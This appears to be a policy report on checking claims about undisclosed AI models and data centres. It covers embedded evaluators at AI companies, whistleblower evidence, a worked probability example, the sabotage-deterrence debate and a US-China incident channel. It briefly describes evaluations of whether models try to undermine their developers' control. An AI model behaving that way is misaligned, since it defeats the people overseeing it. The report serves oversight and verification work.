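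Interviews let inspectors question people who would never volunteer information. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, which sets a precedent for a similar right in an AI treaty. But in Iraq, inspectors could not tell truthful scientists from frightened ones. Polygraph tests would not solve this problem, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening people, even though American intelligence agencies require their staff to take them.

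Employment records can help inspectors decide whom to interview. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the leading models, so a company that hires 200 of them for no obvious purpose will stand out, though they could be working on an ordinary product that the company wants to keep secret. Inspectors could also ask several employees from different departments to sign a statement that the company has no undeclared projects. This would take little effort and would force a dishonest company to involve more people in the lie, but a well-organised one could easily find enough people to sign.

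### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised outsiders "employee-like access" at his company. American nuclear power stations have a similar system, in which the regulator has stationed full-time inspectors since 1978. An evaluator who works in the building can follow up a rumour the same day, whereas an outside tester usually sees only the model the company provides.

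In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees can talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't block publication of METR's reports, and can remove only information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can tell the public if it thinks a removal was unjustified.

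Anthropic's arrangement with another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

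OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, lists METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's project lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

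OpenAI's assessors have restricted access to the evidence that someone looking for an undisclosed model would want. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may speak to. If another employee approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Transluce can ask for more access and report whether OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will send its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

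OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also has legitimate secrets to protect. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the projects because the assessors will see much more than outsiders usually do, but pointed out that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. None is meant to list all of OpenAI's models either. In that respect, the assessors are much like the nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991, who could enter only the buildings that Iraq had declared.

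Short visits also leave too little time to review all the material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. A team in that position could confirm what the company showed it but would be unlikely to notice a model that nobody had mentioned.

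### How testimony can mislead

Evidence from employees can be wrong in the same ways as evidence from defectors. An engineer may know his own project well but have heard about another only secondhand. Companies often use code names and keep many versions of a model, so two employees who report secret models under different names may be describing the same one.

The dispute over OpenAI's evaluators shows how easy it is to overcount witnesses. In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. All three later said that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise. Their agreement is not three independent pieces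 of evidence, because they had been closely involved in the same investigation and anyone could compare the published terms with the promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. He was passing on what they had told him, although they were in a good position to know.

The firings may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, whatever OpenAI's reason was. If so, evaluators learn very little from hearing no complaints.

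Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is meant to keep unverified claims out of Apollo's reports. Requiring independent evidence is sensible, and a similar rule might have kept Curveball's claims out of Colin Powell's speech. Relying on OpenAI's confirmation gives the company under investigation a say over the evidence, though Apollo can tell the public when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. A refusal would be a reason to look further, but OpenAI might refuse because a claim was false or because it was true and embarrassing.

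A witness is most useful when inspectors can check his claim independently. If an engineer says that 4,000 chips in a particular building trained an undeclared model in March, inspectors can compare his account with the building's power records, its declared work and who was on duty.

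## Which checks and responses fit which claim about hidden AI

If an engineer says that a company trained an undeclared model in March on 4,000 chips in one building, the engineer is making four claims: that the company has the chips, that they are in that building, that the company used them for a training run, and that the run produced a model. Investigators could prove the first two without showing that the others are true, so each claim needs its own check.

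The two tables below match these claims to checks and responses. The matches are inferred from the evidence on weapons and AI and are not an official standard.

| Claim | First check | Stronger check | What an empty result shows | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company holds more chips than it admits | Compare its known purchases with its stated total | Count chips and serial numbers at its sites without warning | It probably bought few extra chips in its own name | Smuggled chips, rented chips and chips that partner companies hold |
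| An undeclared data centre exists | Study satellite images and power records of the named place | Visit at short notice | A large site at that place is unlikely, but a small one, or one elsewhere, remains possible | Who uses any site that turns up, and for what |
| A known site ran an undeclared training run | Compare the owner's logs with the site's power use | Put sensors on the power cables and re-run random parts of the declared work | The monitored chips probably did little undeclared training during the monitoring | Disguised training, and anything that happened before the monitoring began |
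| A company or state holds an undisclosed model | Interview staff and look for work that no known model could have done | Account for all the time on its chips and give evaluators access to internal records | Very little, beyond a limit on how many large models it could have trained | Copied, stolen and adapted models |

Before a government asks the owner anything, it should usually finish the checks that the owner can't notice. An owner who learns of the suspicion can move the chips, or clear the site as Syria did at Dair Alzour. Satellite images and purchase records also let a government test a report without exposing its source.

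The right response depends on both the claim and the strength of the evidence. In the table below, "independent support" means a different kind of evidence that does not trace back to the original source.

| Claim | One unchecked report | Independent support | Direct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips than admitted | Inquiry into the company's suppliers | Export enforcement, such as closer licence checks and audits of dealers | Prosecution or sanctions, if someone broke the law |
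| Undeclared data centre | Inquiry by satellite, and protective security at home | Request for an inspection, and export enforcement against the site's suppliers | Sanctions if the site breaks an agreement, and perhaps a larger programme of one's own |
| Undeclared training run | Questions to the owner | Inspection with sensors | The penalties that the law or treaty sets |
| Undisclosed model | Inquiry, and protective security against what the model could do | Interviews and access for evaluators | Orders to disclose and test it if a company holds it; larger defensive programmes if a state does |

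Protective security, such as guarding one's own model weights and repairing weak computer systems, is justified early because it helps against many threats and provokes nobody. Export enforcement costs honest companies some sales, but a government can later grant a licence it has refused. Sanctions need proof that a particular person or company broke a rule, and a secret data centre may not break any, since no treaty yet requires states to declare their data centres.

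A government that expands its own AI programme in response to a claim about a rival's hidden AI should set a date to review the expansion and tie it to what the rival has built, neither of which the United States did during the missile gap.

Sabotage and force are not in the table because none of the four claims, even if proved, shows that anyone is about to do serious harm. To justify either, a government would also need good evidence of what the AI system can do and how its owner intends to use it, and a reason to think that milder measures would fail.

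### An invented report of 50,000 secret chips

Suppose an unnamed official tells a newspaper that a rival state has a secret data centre with 50,000 H100-equivalents in a particular district and is using it to train a model for cyberattacks. The probabilities and costs in this example are invented.

The government first needs a prior probability, and it starts at 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) said that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but might as governments realised how important AI was. Counting chips does not help much, because hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner, and 50,000 could easily be among them.

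| Evidence | Chance of it if the site exists | Chance of it if not | Probability that the site exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 10% |
| The unnamed official's claim | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| Three more newspapers repeat the claim | Same | Same | 31% |
| Satellites find a suitable building in the district | 80% | 10% | 78% |
| A supplier's records show AI servers going there | 50% | 5% | 97% |

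The official might be leaking the story to win support for stricter chip controls, so the claim has a 5% chance of appearing even if there is no site. The satellite search is much more informative because 50,000 H100-equivalents need roughly 50 to 75 megawatts, and a site that size is hard to hide. If the search had found nothing, the probability that the site exists would have fallen to 9%, slightly below its starting value.

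The images also help check the site's claimed size. If the building had cooling for only 15 megawatts, it could hold perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 H100-equivalents. The official would then have been right about the site but have overstated its size by a factor of three or more.

The government needs the probability of a threat to choose a response, and this is lower than the probability that a secret site exists. Suppose a secret site of this kind has a 10% chance of belonging to a project that would do 1,000 units of harm, and is otherwise harmless, perhaps a military cloud service. The threshold rule then gives the lowest probability of a threat at which each response is worthwhile.

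| Response | Cost | Share of the harm it prevents | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective security | 2 | 10% | 2% |
| Export enforcement | 5 | 10% | 5% |
| Sabotage | 200, mostly from retaliation | 40% | 50% |

After the official's claim, the probability that the site exists is 31%, and the probability that it is a threat if it exists is 10%. The probability of a threat is therefore about 3%, so the government should improve its security but not yet tighten export enforcement. The satellite images raise the probability of a threat to about 8%, which justifies both measures. The supplier's records raise it to nearly 10%. Sabotage is still far from justified, and more evidence that the site exists can't change that, because even certainty would raise the probability of a threat to only 10%.

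The government then asks to visit, and the rival refuses. A state with a dangerous project might refuse 90% of the time, but a state with an ordinary military data centre might refuse 60%, so the refusal raises the probability of a threat only to about 14%. The sensible decision is to keep the security and export measures, repeat the request and look for someone who knows what the chips are used for.

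This conclusion depends heavily on the 10% chance that the project is dangerous. If that figure were 60%, the same evidence about the building would put the probability of a threat at 58%, which is above the threshold for sabotage. Satellite images can't show how likely the project is to be dangerous, and two governments with the same images could reasonably disagree about it.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

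Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one state tried to build superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, other states would consider the project dangerous enough to sabotage. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI when the paper came out.

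"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals would see a state's attempt to dominate AI as a threat to their survival and would disrupt it before it succeeded. They would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to make the attempt. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

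Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act first, based on its judgement of what a rival is building. An intelligence error like the one the United States made about Iraq could therefore set off an attack.

Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). In his first example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when the chips are for a planned national cloud computing service. American officials activate their sabotage plans, and China retaliates. In his example of a missed programme, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

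Arnold thinks both errors are likely because chips and data centres are poor measures of progress. A better algorithm can matter as much as hardware, and in January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing than its American competitors. He adds that AI might improve too quickly for spies to keep up, and that each side might strike early because it fears the other is about to.

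Sabotage could hit as many harmless projects as dangerous ones, even if the intelligence were fairly good. Suppose that over a decade a government examines 20 suspicious foreign projects, of which 2 are dangerous. If it recognises 90% of the dangerous ones and mistakes 10% of the harmless ones for dangerous, it will on average sabotage 1.8 of each.

Wang said on television that DeepSeek had about five times as many H100s as SemiAnalysis estimated. His remark shows how an alarming figure can spread. It was not an intelligence assessment, but governments hear similar claims.

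MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a circular argument in the proposal. The proposal's supporters say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line unless it can see when the rival has crossed it, which may require the inspections. MIRI also doubts sabotage would stop a determined state, because developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. It proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

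Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the danger of mistaken attacks comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal, because states that can't see what their rivals are doing would be tempted to strike anyway. They argue that MAIM makes this less likely because states would discuss which projects are unacceptable, accept some inspection and begin with small acts of sabotage that leave time to back down. They answer the circularity objection by saying that deterrence can start with ordinary espionage and develop into formal verification. They also cite projections that superintelligence would take months or years to emerge even after AI systems took over AI research, which would give rivals time to respond.

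Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments attack suspected weapons sites even without an open doctrine of sabotage, as Israel did in Iraq and Syria. The disagreement is over whether such a doctrine would make attacks based on false alarms rarer. Talks and inspections probably would, but two other parts of their case could make such attacks more common.

They expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage against attempts to build superintelligence. If so, sabotage would do less diplomatic damage, and a government would need a lower probability of a threat before acting. In the invented example, halving the diplomatic damage to 100 would lower the required probability from 50% to 25%.

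Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if a rival hardens its project against sabotage and refuses to negotiate, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a company may harden its data centre just to protect its models from theft. Treating that as proof of hostility would repeat American analysts' mistake of taking Iraq's secret purchases as a sign of a nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja do advise states to avoid hardening that looks like a drastic escalation, though a rival may not be able to tell which kind of hardening it is seeing.

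*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes another problem with hardening. If projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack will remain, without the small early steps that were supposed to leave time for correcting mistakes.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a sabotage regime can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Both conditions may hold today for very large data centres. But satellites may miss sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the first condition may not hold for them. The proposal is therefore weakest where reports are hardest to confirm.

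### Inspection, whistleblowing and enforcement in the proposed agreements

An agreement could give governments a way to check such reports before acting on them. MIRI's proposal, by Scher and colleagues, is a full draft treaty. Baker and colleagues describe a system for verifying whatever rules states agree on, as does a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the technical measures in these and five other proposals, but not the penalties. The Oxford column below is based on their comparison.

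| | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues (Oxford) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Inspectors at monitored sites; challenge inspections | On-site and challenge inspections, with devices that monitor chips | On-site and challenge inspections; inspections of chip factories |
| Staff | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and checks on where researchers work | Whistleblower programmes with a narrow scope and private reporting; interviews | Whistleblower protection and interviews |
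| Enforcement | Diplomacy and sanctions, then other ways to disrupt a project | Several parties approve any enforcement that uses the monitoring devices | Outside the comparison |

All three include challenge inspections and some provision for whistleblowers, but the first two differ most over enforcement. Scher and colleagues would let members escalate beyond sanctions if a state kept working towards superintelligence, and they compare this with past interventions against nuclear programmes. Baker and colleagues concentrate on verification and worry that verification tools could be abused. They suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation. Under such an agreement, the rival's refusal in the invented example would have broken a promise and given other governments grounds for sanctions, even without proof of what was in the building.

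The right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention has gone unused for decades, partly because accusers fear exposing their sources or being wrong. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by making short-notice visits routine, so that requesting one would not be a public accusation. Routine visits would also intrude more on honest companies, and their benefit is an inference from the chemical and nuclear cases.

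Whistleblower programmes could start sooner than most of the technical checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that states could set up these programmes and interviews in less than a year. It recommends reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. Interviewing scientists in neutral places might have helped in Iraq, although they also feared for relatives who would have stayed behind.

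MIRI's draft would probably produce the most accusations because its limits are the lowest. It bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest it allows outside monitored sites, would take about five years to reach the upper limit but 18 days to reach the lower one. Inspectors could receive many reports about small, cheap sites that satellites can't find. Scher and colleagues defend low limits on the grounds that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and that the computing needed to reach the same ability falls by about two-thirds each year.

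The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs MIRI's draft agreement, so in a dispute between them, the accused state would sit on the council handling the case. The draft partly compensates by supporting each country's own efforts to verify the other's activities. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject a system that relies on voluntary declarations. They also concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

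### The incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to something much smaller. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Both governments expected the next exchange in the dialogue by the end of November.

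The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He points out that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on when to notify each other.

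On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. He said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

Six days later the United States announced its new licensing rule for chip shipments to Southeast Asia. The rule also covers Brazil and exempts US-based companies, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures.

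At that meeting the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for AI always to remain under human control. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working.

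The channel is for incidents, and the published terms do not require either country to declare its data centres or admit inspectors. If both sides were willing, a government that had found a suspicious building could still use the channel to ask about it privately before acting. A simple denial would be weak evidence, but the rival might offer details that the government could check against satellite images or trade records, such as who supplied the servers and when the building opened.
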